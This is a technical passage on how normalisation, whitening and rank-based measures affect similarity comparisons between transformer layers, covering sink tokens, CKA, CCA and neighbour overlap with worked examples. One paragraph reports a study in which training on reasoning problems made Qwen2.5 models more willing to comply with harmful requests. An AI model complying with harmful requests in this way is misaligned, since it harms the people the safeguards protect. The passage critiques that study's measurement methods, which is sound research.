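| Procedure | Spread of ordinary tokens | Value of the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize all 512 tokens | 0.02 | 22.6 |
| Standardize all 512, then delete the sink | 0.02 | deleted |
| Delete the sink, then standardize | 1 | deleted |
| Compute the statistics without the sink, then apply them to all 512 | 1 | about 1,000 |

Of these procedures, only deleting the sink token first removes it and leaves the other tokens intact. Scaling each state to unit length before standardizing helps only partly. If the states have 4,096 coordinates and each ordinary token's coordinates are standard normal, these tokens end up with a standard deviation of about 0.33 in the affected coordinate, instead of 1.

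Averaging over a passage raises the same issue, because a sink value that is constant across passages adds less to the average of a longer one. A value of 1,000 adds 10 to the average of a 100-token passage but only 2 to that of a 500-token passage. Centring the averages won't remove this variation, so the sink has to be scaled or excluded before averaging.

### Separate or pooled statistics

Researchers usually compute the mean and standard deviation separately at each layer. This works for finding which words are alike within a layer, but it can distort claims about change between layers.

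Standardizing each layer erases the growth of the residual stream's norm with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that this norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Some growth is expected from addition alone. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so the norm grows roughly as √L, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives. The norm grows faster when updates point the same way as the existing state.

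Researchers disagree about whether this growth in norm means anything. Several proposed architectures suppress it as a defect. *LayerRoPE* (2026) argues that it is part of a code for depth, because the learned normalisation weights of 16 language models change with depth along a largely shared path. This pattern is regular, but it doesn't by itself show that the models use it to tell layers apart. The dispute matters little for CKA and cosine, which ignore a layer's overall scale, but it matters for Euclidean distances and the size of updates. A researcher who standardizes each layer can at least plot the average norm alongside the other results.

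Standardizing each layer with its own statistics also inflates coordinates that hardly vary. Suppose two layers share 700 independent coordinates exactly, and each has another 68 that contain only tiny, unrelated rounding errors. Their raw CKA is practically 1. After standardization, each error coordinate counts as much as each shared one, and CKA falls to 700/768, or 0.91. A minimum standard deviation prevents this if coordinates below it are left out or not enlarged. The minimum should be the same at every layer, and a coordinate left out at one layer should be left out at all of them.

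The third problem is that a standardized state no longer equals the previous one plus an update. Write zₗ = (hₗ − μₗ)/σₗ for one coordinate. Substituting the update equation gives

zₗ₊₁ − zₗ = (σₗ/σₗ₊₁ − 1) zₗ + (Fₗ − F̄ₗ)/σₗ₊₁

where F̄ₗ is the average update over tokens. The last term is what the layer wrote for this token beyond the average, and the term before it comes from the change of units. Suppose a coordinate has mean zero at both layers and its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. A token that keeps the value 3 goes from a z-score of 3 to 1.5. It appears to have received an update of −1.5, although the layer added nothing to it.

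Pooled statistics avoid this by using one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, computed over all layers together. The difference between standardized states is then exactly Fₗ/σ, and growth remains visible. However, a coordinate can still be larger in some layers than in others. For example, a model might have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, with one coordinate whose standard deviation is 100 in two layers and 1 in the rest. All other coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 in every layer. In the two extreme layers, the unusual coordinate accounts for 71% of the raw variance. Dividing by its pooled standard deviation of 25 cuts that share to 0.4%, but also reduces its standard deviation in the other 30 layers to 0.04. Layers with large states also have more influence on the pooled statistics.

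Pooled statistics are the better default for a claim about how much a layer changes the states. Comparing results from pooled and separate statistics is informative when they differ. If a boundary appears only with separate statistics, the researcher should plot each layer's standard deviations, because an abrupt change in them at the same depth could have produced the boundary. If it appears only with pooled statistics, the layer may have changed mainly the scale of its coordinates, and the researcher has to decide whether scale is part of the claim.

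In either case the statistics can come from other texts. *LLM Microscope* (2025) computed them on separate subsets of its question sets to prevent information leaking between examples. It found that z-scoring barely changed its classifiers' performance. This is weak evidence about the states themselves, since a probe with weak regularisation can adjust its parameters to offset the change.

### What surveys and benchmarks advise

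Timkey and van Schijndel consider corrections such as standardization necessary before any analysis based on similarity. Klabunde and colleagues are more cautious in their survey, arguing that each normalization treats states that differ only by that operation as equivalent, so it is appropriate only if the difference doesn't matter. The survey does not test this conceptual argument.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) runs 24 similarity measures through six tests. Two of the measures rotate one layer's states to fit another's as closely as possible and score the remaining mismatch. They differ only in preprocessing. Orthogonal Procrustes first scales each whole matrix to unit norm, while the Procrustes size-and-shape distance keeps the original size. On BERT models trained to classify film reviews, scaling improved the ranking of layers by their distance from each other (an average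 correlation of 0.99 against 0.89 without scaling), but it made the measure much worse at separating models trained on different proportions of random labels (a score of 0.49 against 0.86). Both results come from a single model and dataset.

The benchmark recommends linear CKA or distance correlation for language models, but the only ones it tested were BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, mostly at the last layer. It also did not vary the preprocessing of each measure, so its ranking does not show whether to z-score states before computing CKA. The best direct evidence for z-scoring is still the 2021 comparison with human ratings. That comparison supports z-scoring for comparing words within a layer, but it did not test whether z-scoring correctly locates boundaries between layers.

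## Whitening each layer

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so it also removes the dominant directions spread across many coordinates that standardization leaves in place. It is the most thorough of the controls, since afterwards no shared mean, coordinate, token or direction can dominate a layer. However, directions that contain only noise then count as much as all the others, which causes most of the problems with whitening.

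### From the covariance matrix to a whitening map

Let X hold a layer's states for n tokens, with the column means subtracted. The covariance matrix is

C = XᵀX / n = UΛUᵀ

where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances along them. A whitening map W turns each state h into z = W(h − μ), where μ is the mean state, so that the new states have identity covariance. This requires WCWᵀ = I. The simplest solution is

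W = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

which rotates the state onto the principal components and then divides each component by its standard deviation. This is PCA whitening. Rotating the result does not disturb the identity covariance, so there are infinitely many other solutions. ZCA whitening, for example, rotates back to the original coordinates with W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. Of all the solutions, it changes the states least on average.

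The choice between PCA and ZCA has no effect on comparisons within a layer. For every whitening map, the dot product of two whitened states is

z·z′ = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

so the cosines and distances are the same. Linear CKA and matrix-based entropy don't depend on the choice either, because rotation leaves both unchanged.

The choice between PCA and ZCA whitening matters when a researcher whitens two layers separately and then compares a token's states across them. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that coordinates A and B are independent, and that A has slightly more variance than B at layer 5 and slightly less at layer 6. PCA whitening puts the coordinate with the larger variance first, so A comes first at layer 5 and B comes first at layer 6. A token that is one standard deviation above the mean in A and average in B becomes (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 6. The cosine between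 the two is 0, although the token has barely changed. ZCA whitening gives (1, 0) at both layers and a cosine of 1. Using a single map for both layers also solves the problem, because the extra rotation cancels out. The choice also affects tools that read individual coordinates, such as sparse probes.

Whitening handles a sink token better than standardization does. With n tokens and width d, the whitened matrix has a squared norm of nd, and the sink token's squared length is at most n − 1. The token therefore accounts for at most about 1/d of the total, or 0.02% at a width of 4,096. The other tokens lose most of their variation along the sink's direction, but that is only one of thousands of directions.

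### What happens to the small directions

In practice, researchers often add a small constant ε, called a ridge, to every variance before inverting. The whitened cosine of two centred states or directions u and v is then

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹v / √(uᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹u · vᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹v)

A layer might have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100, 1 and 0.01. The states (10, 1, 0.1) and (10, −1, 0.1) then have a raw cosine of 99.01/101.01, or 0.98, because the first coordinate dominates. Full whitening divides the coordinates by 10, 1 and 0.1, which gives (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with a cosine of 1/3. The disagreement in the second coordinate barely affected the raw cosine, but after whitening it counts as much as the agreement in the first.

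Now suppose the third coordinate is only noise, so that its sign is random. In the raw states this makes almost no difference. After full whitening it determines whether the two states look somewhat alike or somewhat opposed:

| Treatment | Cosine if the third values have the same sign | Cosine if they have opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Full whitening | 0.33 | −0.33 |
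| Whitening with a ridge of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Whitening with a ridge of 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dropping the third coordinate, then whitening | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two coordinates alone give a whitened cosine of zero. A ridge of 0.1 gives a cosine close to zero because it lies between the variances of the noise and the second coordinate. A ridge of 10 suppresses the noise but also restores much of the first coordinate's dominance. The right ridge therefore depends on the variance below which coordinates are noise, which is easy to see in an invented example but rarely known for a real layer.

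### Linear CKA on fully whitened layers

Recall that linear CKA weights each match between principal components, (uᵢ·vⱼ)², by the variances of the two components. Whitening makes all the variances equal to 1. For two layers of the same width d, the formula becomes

CKA = (1/d) Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² = (1/d) Σᵢ ρᵢ²

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations, the correlations that CCA finds between the two layers. Kornblith and colleagues derive this identity. CKA on whitened layers is therefore a form of CCA. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, CCA treats two representations as alike when they span the same linear subspace, however differently they stretch it.

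Whitening makes CKA uninformative when there are too few tokens. With n tokens, the centred columns of a layer's matrix lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If the layers are at least n − 1 wide, each one generally spans that whole space, so the CKA between any two whitened layers is 1, whatever they encode. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same value for all full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of examples.

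The problem does not end once n exceeds d. If two layers are unrelated, the d components of one span a randomly oriented subspace of the n − 1 dimensions. A component of the other layer has an expected squared projection of d/(n − 1) onto that subspace, and averaging over all components gives

expected CKA ≈ d/(n − 1)

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance value of CKA after whitening is 0.41 for 10,000 tokens, 0.08 for 50,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. The chance value of ordinary CKA depends on the participation ratio instead of the width. At OLMo's raw participation ratio of 43, two unrelated layers would score only about 0.004 with 10,000 tokens, so whitening raises the chance value almost a hundredfold. These figures assume independent tokens, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real chance values may be higher.

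Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image-recognition networks trained from different starting points. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the corresponding one. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. With the mean squared canonical correlation, it was 10.6% of the time, which is about chance. SVCCA, which drops small components first, did little better at any threshold they tried. But in transformers trained from different starting points, all the measures performed well above chance, and the squared canonical correlation was among the slightly better ones. Convolutional layers can have more values per image than the dataset has images, so the poor result in the image networks may come from the sample size rather than from equal weighting itself.

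### Three remedies and their settings

Adding a ridge ε replaces each component's variance λ with λ/(λ + ε) in the CKA formula. When ε is far smaller than every variance, all the weights are close to 1 and the result approaches CCA. When ε is far larger than every variance, the weights are nearly proportional to λ and the result approaches ordinary CKA. Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar continuum for canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA. A boundary that appears at one ridge and disappears at another therefore depends on how heavily the low-variance directions are weighted, so plotting the result over a wide range of ε is useful.

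Using the same ε for every layer can distort a comparison across depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, the norm grows 4.4-fold, so variances grow roughly 19-fold. A ridge that suppresses noise in the first layer could then be 19 times weaker, relative to the variances, in the last. Setting ε to a fixed fraction of each layer's typical variance avoids this. The median variance is a safer reference than the mean, which a single dominant direction can inflate. However, the median is zero if most directions have no measured variance.

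Truncation keeps the top k principal components and whitens only those. If a researcher chooses k to retain 99% of the variance, k will differ between layers, which can create a boundary between them. If layer 5 keeps 50 components and layer 6 keeps 200, CKA between the two whitened layers cannot exceed √(50/200), or 0.5, even if the 200 include all of the 50. Keeping the same k at every layer removes this limit.

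Truncation also assumes that the small components are noise. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) examined GPT-2 small on prompts meant to provoke different kinds of error. Some led the model toward the wrong meaning of a word, and others asked about things that don't exist. The last 256 of 768 components held less than 0.1% of the variance, yet states from these two groups differed significantly in those components in 16 of 20 runs. With only 15 prompts per group, this is weak evidence. Korun also reports that another whitened measure separated two groups in 13 of 20 runs with 15 prompts per group, but in only one run with 30 per group. The 20 runs used the same prompts with different random seeds, so they could not show that the result depended on the prompts.

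The third remedy is to estimate μ and C on one set of texts and whiten another. The variance of the new states then shows how reliable the map is. If the estimate were perfect, their average variance would be 1. For independent Gaussian states it is

n/(n − d − 2)

which is 1.69 for 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 tokens, and 5.5 for 5,000 tokens. Most of the excess is in directions whose variance the first sample underestimated. Whole texts should go to one set or the other, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to test the map fairly. The researcher must also decide how to divide the texts. More tokens for estimating C make the map more accurate, but CKA on the remaining tokens still needs far more tokens than dimensions.

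### Mixed evidence from sentence embeddings

Much of the earlier evidence on whitening comes from sentence embeddings, which are single vectors for whole sentences. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) averaged the token states of each sentence, combined the first and last layers, and compared the cosine similarities of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They used seven datasets, including SICK. The scores below are rank correlations multiplied by 100.

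| Model | Average before whitening | Average after | Change on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.97 | 67.76 | −3.47 |
| RoBERTa | 59.53 | 67.72 | −1.19 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 | 68.30 | −5.53 |
| LaBSE | 71.56 | 71.71 | −5.09 |

Whitening raised the average score of all four models, by 4.79 points in BERT and 8.19 in RoBERTa, but lowered each model's SICK score. LaBSE's average barely rose, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its training on matching translated sentences. They did not test centring or standardization alone. Some of the gain may come from subtracting the mean rather than equalising the variances, since centring improved cosines in most of the models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied.

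Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that the benefit of whitening depends on the task and the model. On sentence similarity, whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but hurt OpenAI's embedding model. On classification, it lowered the average accuracy of all eight models tested. The loss was 2.5 to 4.1 points for the four models with 768 dimensions, 7.2 for OpenAI's with 1,536, and 13.9 to 15.2 for the three with 4,096. The paper's text mentions a drop of up to 11 points, but that figure applies to one dataset. LLaMA's accuracy fell by almost 30 points on two others, from 90.36% to 60.80% on customer reviews and from 90.27% to 60.82% on question types.

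A refitted linear classifier can undo whitening when no direction has zero variance, so these losses must come from fitting the classifier to a limited sample. In the extreme case, where the number of sentences n is no larger than the width, full whitening places every pair of sentences at exactly the same distance, √(2n). A classifier trained on some of the sentences then has nothing to generalise from, because every other sentence is equally far from all the training examples.

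The large losses on the customer-review and question datasets fit this explanation, since the first has 3,777 sentences, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions, and the second has 5,956. But it doesn't fully explain the results. AnglE-LLaMA, a fine-tuned version with the same width, still reached 72.26% on the customer reviews, so the whitened sentences cannot all have been equally far apart. The results on MRPC, the smallest dataset, are also inconclusive. LLaMA lost only 5 points there, but about two-thirds of MRPC's pairs have the same label, so always guessing that label would score about as well as LLaMA's 66.81% after whitening.

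### Whitening in recent work

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, predicting which image encoder would work best with a given language model. They trained 210 combinations of 70 encoders and three language models, measured each on 11 benchmarks, and checked how well a similarity score between the encoder and the language model predicted the results. The score was the share of nearest neighbours that an image and its caption have in common, computed after PCA whitening with a ridge of 0.0001. Whitening, together with scaling to unit length, raised the average rank correlation with benchmark performance from 0.194 to 0.782. Most of the gain over conventional whitening came from the ridge, and dropping small components as well brought no clear improvement. In the full method, the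 correlation was 0.829, 0.850 and 0.846 for ridges of 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.0005, so the exact value mattered little within this range.

This is good evidence that whitening can improve a similarity score, because the whitening map was fitted without the benchmark results. But it concerns image encoders and language models, not the layers of one model. The gain also need not come from equal variances. Whitening raised the correlation for CCA from 0.217 to 0.448, even though invertible linear maps don't change plain CCA scores. Another step must have produced that gain, perhaps the scaling to unit length or a penalty within the CCA calculation.

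Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitened cosines to compare two directions at every layer of Qwen2.5 models, one separating correct from incorrect solutions and the other separating refusing from complying. Training these models on harmless reasoning problems had made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. The whitened cosine between the two directions was positive in the earliest layers but negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model, where it reached −0.747. Zhu and colleagues interpret the negative values as a sign that better reasoning moves the model away from safe behaviour.

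These values are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues estimated each covariance matrix from only 600 states, while the models have widths of 2,048 and 3,584. At least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one therefore had no measured variance. With their ridge of 0.001, each of these directions receives a weight of 1,000, while a direction with a measured variance of 1 receives a weight of about 1. Unless the two directions being compared lie almost entirely within the span of the 600 states, their whitened cosine mostly reflects their components outside that span. The ridge is also the same at every layer, so growing variances could explain part of the trend with depth.

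Even with an ideal covariance matrix, a negative whitened cosine would not show that moving along one direction reduces the component along the other. That depends on the ordinary dot product, which can have the opposite sign. In the worked example, the same two states had a raw cosine of 0.98 and a whitened cosine of −0.33. Zhu and colleagues also measured the movement without whitening. In the 7B model, training shifted the states away from the refusal direction at all five selected layers. In the 3B model, it shifted them away from the refusal direction at some of the seven selected layers and toward it at others, although the whitened cosine was negative at all seven.

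### Does whitening recover a more meaningful inner product?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a reason for whitening besides correcting unequal variances. A language model computes a token's logit as h·w, where h is the final state after normalisation and w is the token's vector in the output matrix. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every w by Aw and every h by (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves all the logits unchanged. This replacement can change the ordinary cosine between two output vectors, so the model's predictions don't determine that cosine.

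Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing the inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary freely without the other, as the language of a word can vary without its grammatical gender. In a causal inner product, the directions of such concepts are orthogonal. Under further assumptions, they estimate it as

⟨w, w′⟩ = wᵀ C_w⁻¹ w′

where C_w is the covariance of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. This equals the dot product after whitening, and replacing w by Aw does not change it. On this view, whitening removes an arbitrary feature of the coordinates rather than part of the representation.

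The argument applies to output vectors, but a layer comparison concerns states. The matching inner product for states is hᵀC_w h′, which gives more weight to directions in which the output vectors vary more. Whitening the states by their own covariance gives hᵀC_h⁻¹h′ instead. Both inner products are unaffected by A, but they agree only if C_h⁻¹ is proportional to C_w. So invariance alone isn't enough to single out the whitening that researchers usually apply to a layer. It also doesn't require counting every token once, since a covariance weighted by word frequency would be equally invariant.

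The choice of A is also more limited inside the network. RMS normalisation divides a state by its ordinary length, so stretching the residual stream along one direction would generally change what the next layer computes. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly objects that batch normalisation applies an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour, so it is unclear that a similarity measure should ignore such maps. Kornblith and colleagues' evidence that scale carries information supports this objection.

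In thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost orthogonal under most inner products. Finding that unrelated concepts are orthogonal after whitening is therefore informative only if related concepts are not orthogonal and the contrast is clearer than with the ordinary dot product.

### When whitening makes related planes look unrelated

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) provides a case where this disagreement affects the interpretation. Zhang and Marin-Llobet wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. At each sentence, a model could track two timers: the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. In the middle layer of ten models, they averaged the states for each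 of three values of a timer. Each timer's three averages define a plane.

The smallest angle between the two planes averaged 53.9°, compared with 79.7° for unrelated planes. The researchers then applied within-class whitening, which uses only the variation among states with the same timer value:

C = (1/n) Σₜ (hₜ − m_y(t))(hₜ − m_y(t))ᵀ

Here m_y(t) is the average state for the timer value at sentence t. After this whitening, the angle between the planes moved into the range for unrelated planes, and each plane contained less information about the other timer.

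For example, suppose a change in one timer moves the state by (10, 5, 0) and a change in the other moves it by (10, 0, 5). The cosine between the two movements is 0.80, an angle of 37°. If the within-class standard deviations are 10, 1 and 1, whitening turns the movements into (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), with a cosine of 0.04 and an angle of 88°. Both timers still move the state along the first coordinate, but only by one standard deviation, compared with five along the second or third.

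Zhang and Marin-Llobet conclude that shared covariance contributes to the overlap, but their other results suggest that whitening also removed some real alignment. The direction that the two planes share most closely has 5.1 times the variance of a random direction. A classifier restricted to this direction decoded the language timer 20.6 percentage points above chance, about 47% of what the whole language plane achieved. Planes fitted to shuffled labels averaged only about 11 points above chance, even though they had two dimensions. When the researchers removed the shared direction, the angle between the remaining directions rose from 54.8° to 78.3°, so most of the overlap was in the direction they removed.

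The two timers vary independently, so supporters of the causal inner product could regard the near-orthogonal whitened planes as the correct description. That is reasonable for measuring how well a classifier can tell the timers apart given the noise. But the raw angle is more relevant to whether the model uses some of the same directions for both timers, and the whitened angle would suggest the wrong answer to that question.

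The same difference could affect a comparison across layers. If the raw planes moved apart at some layer but the whitened planes looked unrelated at every layer, whitening would hide the change. A researcher can check for this by plotting the angle between the raw planes and the angle between the whitened planes at each layer, along with the accuracy of a classifier restricted to the direction the planes share most closely.

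## Rank-based, neighbourhood and other robust similarity measures

Whitening and the other controls so far change the states before a researcher compares them. A researcher can also leave the states alone and compare only orderings, so that a value of 6,000 counts no more than any other value that comes first. How much protection this gives depends on what the measure puts in order, and several quite different measures share the word "rank":

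- Coordinate-rank correlation takes two states, ranks the coordinates of each from smallest to largest, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of ranks.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes a similarity for every pair of tokens within each layer, then correlates these values between layers. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the neuroscientists who introduced it used Pearson correlation within a layer and Spearman correlation between layers.
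- Nearest-neighbour overlap finds each token's k closest tokens in both layers and reports the average share that the two lists have in common.
- The triplet similarity index (TSI) reports how often two layers agree on which of two tokens is closer to a third. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, introduced it together with a quadruplet index (QSI), which compares the distances within two separate pairs.

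### What an extreme coordinate or token can still do

Ranking coordinates works well against a single outlier dimension. In the opening example, two states of width 768 had a cosine of 0.82 because they shared the value 60 in one coordinate. Ranking turns the 60 into rank 768, and a shared top rank adds only about 3/768, or 0.004, to the Spearman correlation. This is consistent with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that similarities matched human judgments better after ranking. However, ranking does not remove a shared mean vector spread over many coordinates. If the coordinates' means differ from one another as much as the states vary around them, two otherwise unrelated states have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 and a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

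RSA ranks the cosines only after computing them, which can be too late. Suppose four tokens have the values 60, 20, −10 and −40 in one coordinate at both of two layers. Their other 767 coordinates are random numbers with variance one, unrelated between the layers. The expected cosines are then the same at both layers:

| Values of the two tokens | Expected cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 | 0.53 | 1 |
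| −10 and −40 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 20 and −10 | −0.20 | 3 |
| 60 and −10 | −0.31 | 4 |
| 20 and −40 | −0.48 | 5 |
| 60 and −40 | −0.75 | 6 |

The random coordinates typically shift each cosine by 0.01 to 0.03, which rarely changes the order, so the Spearman correlation between the layers is almost always 1. If the researcher deletes the shared coordinate, all six cosines fall close to zero and their order at one layer is unrelated to their order at the other. Ranking the cosines could not help because the shared coordinate had already determined their order. Ranking does help against a constant coordinate, which mostly preserves the order.

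The next table applies the measures to whole layers. Each comparison uses 10,000 tokens and two layers of width 768 that share only what is stated in the column heading. Distances are Euclidean except in the last row.

| Measure | Nothing shared | +60 or −60 in one coordinate of every token | 6,000 in one coordinate of a single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.07 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
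| RSA with ranked distances | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| TSI | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| The same, using dot products | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The ±60 coordinate splits the tokens into two halves. In half of all triplets, one token lies on the anchor's side and the other does not, so both layers agree on which is closer. The layers agree on half of the remaining triplets by chance, which gives a TSI of 0.75. Neighbour overlap hardly rises because each token's ten neighbours come from the 5,000 tokens on its own side, and the coordinate doesn't distinguish among those. A coordinate with a different value for every token could affect neighbour overlap much more.

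A single extreme token has little influence on RSA and TSI because it appears in only 2 of every 10,000 pairs and 3 of every 10,000 triplets. But centring can spread its effect to the other tokens. In a text of 128 tokens, a value of 6,000 on one token raises the column mean to about 47. Subtracting that mean leaves about −47 in that column for all the other tokens, and the mean cosine of otherwise unrelated tokens rises from 0 to about 0.74.

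### How far CKA falls when a few points move

Linear CKA puts no such limit on the influence of one row. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some rows of a centred matrix X stay in place and the rest all move the same distance in one direction. If S is the set of rows that stay, ρ is their share and PR is the participation ratio of X, then the CKA between X and the altered copy approaches

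CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √PR

as the distance grows. The formula also covers a single displaced row. With 10,000 rows, a participation ratio of 100 and a displaced row of typical original length, the limit is about 0.001, although the two matrices have 9,999 identical rows.

The row has to move far to lower CKA much. If it moves c times the typical length, CKA is roughly 1/√(1 + c⁴PR/n²) for n rows. In the same example, a move of 10 typical lengths leaves CKA above 0.98, and a move of 42 cuts it to about half. A move of 310, which matches the first token's relative length in Llama-3.1-8B, cuts it to about 0.01. A massive activation in both layers therefore pushes CKA toward 1, while one only in the later layer pushes it toward 0. The CKA map will show a sharp border where the activation first appears, even if no other token has changed.

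Davari and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same, yet linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby points more weight, also fell, except at the narrowest width they tried. They regard that width as less informative because it captures only very local relationships. It also needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that its scores varied slightly more between samples of 30,000 images than linear CKA scores varied between samples of 10,000.

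In a trained image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved all the states of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to almost zero, though one linear classifier could still classify both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the state of just one image out of 10,000 also produced low CKA, but only at much larger distances. They then trained a network to match CKA maps they had chosen. Making all its layers look alike lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and matching a map shaped like a Christmas tree lowered it by the same amount.

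These were deliberate manipulations of image networks, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may never encounter such changes. Still, the manipulations show that networks with similar accuracy can have very different CKA maps. A version of the single-row case also occurs naturally in language models whenever a sink token grows within a few layers.

### Perturbing 2% of the points

Soares and colleagues ran a similar test on more measures. They copied a set of points, moved 2% of the points in the copy, and compared the copy with the original. Each moved point went in a random direction, by a chosen multiple of the average distance between points. One dataset had 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, and the other had a vision transformer's states for 10,000 images. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

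TSI has a guaranteed minimum in this test because triplets without a displaced point must still agree. If U of N points stay in place, the share of such triplets is

U(U − 1)(U − 2) / (N(N − 1)(N − 2))

which is 0.941 for 980 of 1,000 points. QSI compares four points at a time, so its minimum is lower, at 0.922.

| Measure | Score as the displacement grows | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | falls to near 0 | none |
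| Neighbour overlap with dot products | falls to near 0 | none |
| Neighbour overlap with Euclidean distance | stays near 1 | none |
| SVCCA and PWCCA, two variants of CCA | decline noticeably, but less than CKA | none |
| TSI | stays stable | 0.941 |
| QSI | stays stable | 0.922 |

Soares and colleagues describe the TSI scores as matching the 94% bound. But one would expect scores of about 0.97, because triplets with a displaced point should still agree about half the time by chance.

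Soares and colleagues traced the failure of neighbour overlap to the use of dot products, which is standard in many implementations. A dot product scales with the length of both vectors, so a very long vector has a larger dot product with a given state than any ordinary vector does, provided its angle with that state is less than 90 degrees. The displaced point becomes a hub, a point that appears among the neighbours of a large part of the dataset. With 20 displaced points, about ten have a positive dot product with any given state, enough to fill a list of ten neighbours. Under Euclidean distance, the same points are far from everything and are almost never neighbours, so moving them should change the neighbours of only a few other points.

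A sink token could act as a hub in a language model for the same reason. In the earlier table, the extreme token is a neighbour of half the other tokens in each layer and of a quarter in both layers, which raises the overlap from 0.001 to 0.03. With one neighbour instead of ten, the overlap rises to about 0.25, although the layers have nothing else in common.

The experiment put outliers in only one of the two sets, while a common-cause artifact usually involves outliers in both. For that case, the proof shows that if two otherwise unrelated layers share the same 2% of outliers, TSI can rise from 0.50 to at most 0.53. But the proof does not limit the effect of an outlier dimension, which alters every state and leaves no points unchanged. TSI reached 0.75 in that case, as the earlier table shows.

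### What ranking discards

Rankings show which of two distances is larger, but not by how much. Soares and colleagues give an example with four points on a line, at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large. Moving the last point to D + 1 halves the gap between the last two points. TSI stays at 1 because each point's neighbours keep the same order, but QSI drops to 1/3. A layer that only moved existing groups of tokens further apart could also leave TSI unchanged.

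Soares and colleagues reply that, under suitable conditions, the order of the distances determines the whole arrangement, up to rotation and overall scale, as the number of points grows without limit. With a finite number of points, the order can leave much of the arrangement undetermined. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that two sets of states can have all their distances in the same order and still have a CKA close to zero. This may be uncommon in practice. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, allowing any order-preserving distortion of the distances explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit did.

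Ranking coordinates also increases the influence of uninformative ones. Suppose two states of width 768 have identical values near +3 or −3 in 100 coordinates, half of them positive, and unrelated noise of about 0.01 in the other 668. Their cosine similarity is above 0.999, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.34 because the noise determines the order of the 668 middle ranks. Like whitening, ranking magnifies differences that were negligible in the original states.

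Coordinate ranks also depend on the choice of axes. For example, the states (2, 1) and (3, −1) have a rank correlation of 1, because the first coordinate is larger in both. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (2.83, 1.41), and the rank correlation becomes −1, while the cosine stays at 0.71. Measures based on Euclidean distances between tokens don't have this problem, because rotation preserves those distances.

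### The number of neighbours and the number of tokens

Neighbour overlap depends on k and on the number of tokens, m, because each token's k-th nearest neighbour is usually closer in a larger sample. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of sample size on image collections of 256 to 16,384 items, with k fixed at 10. As the collections grew, the median overlap for pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it stayed almost constant for language models that differed only in their random seed.

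The scores were much more stable when k grew in proportion to m. At the same ratio k/m, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%, while those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. A researcher who deletes many tokens as a control should therefore reduce k in the same proportion before comparing the overlap with its original value.

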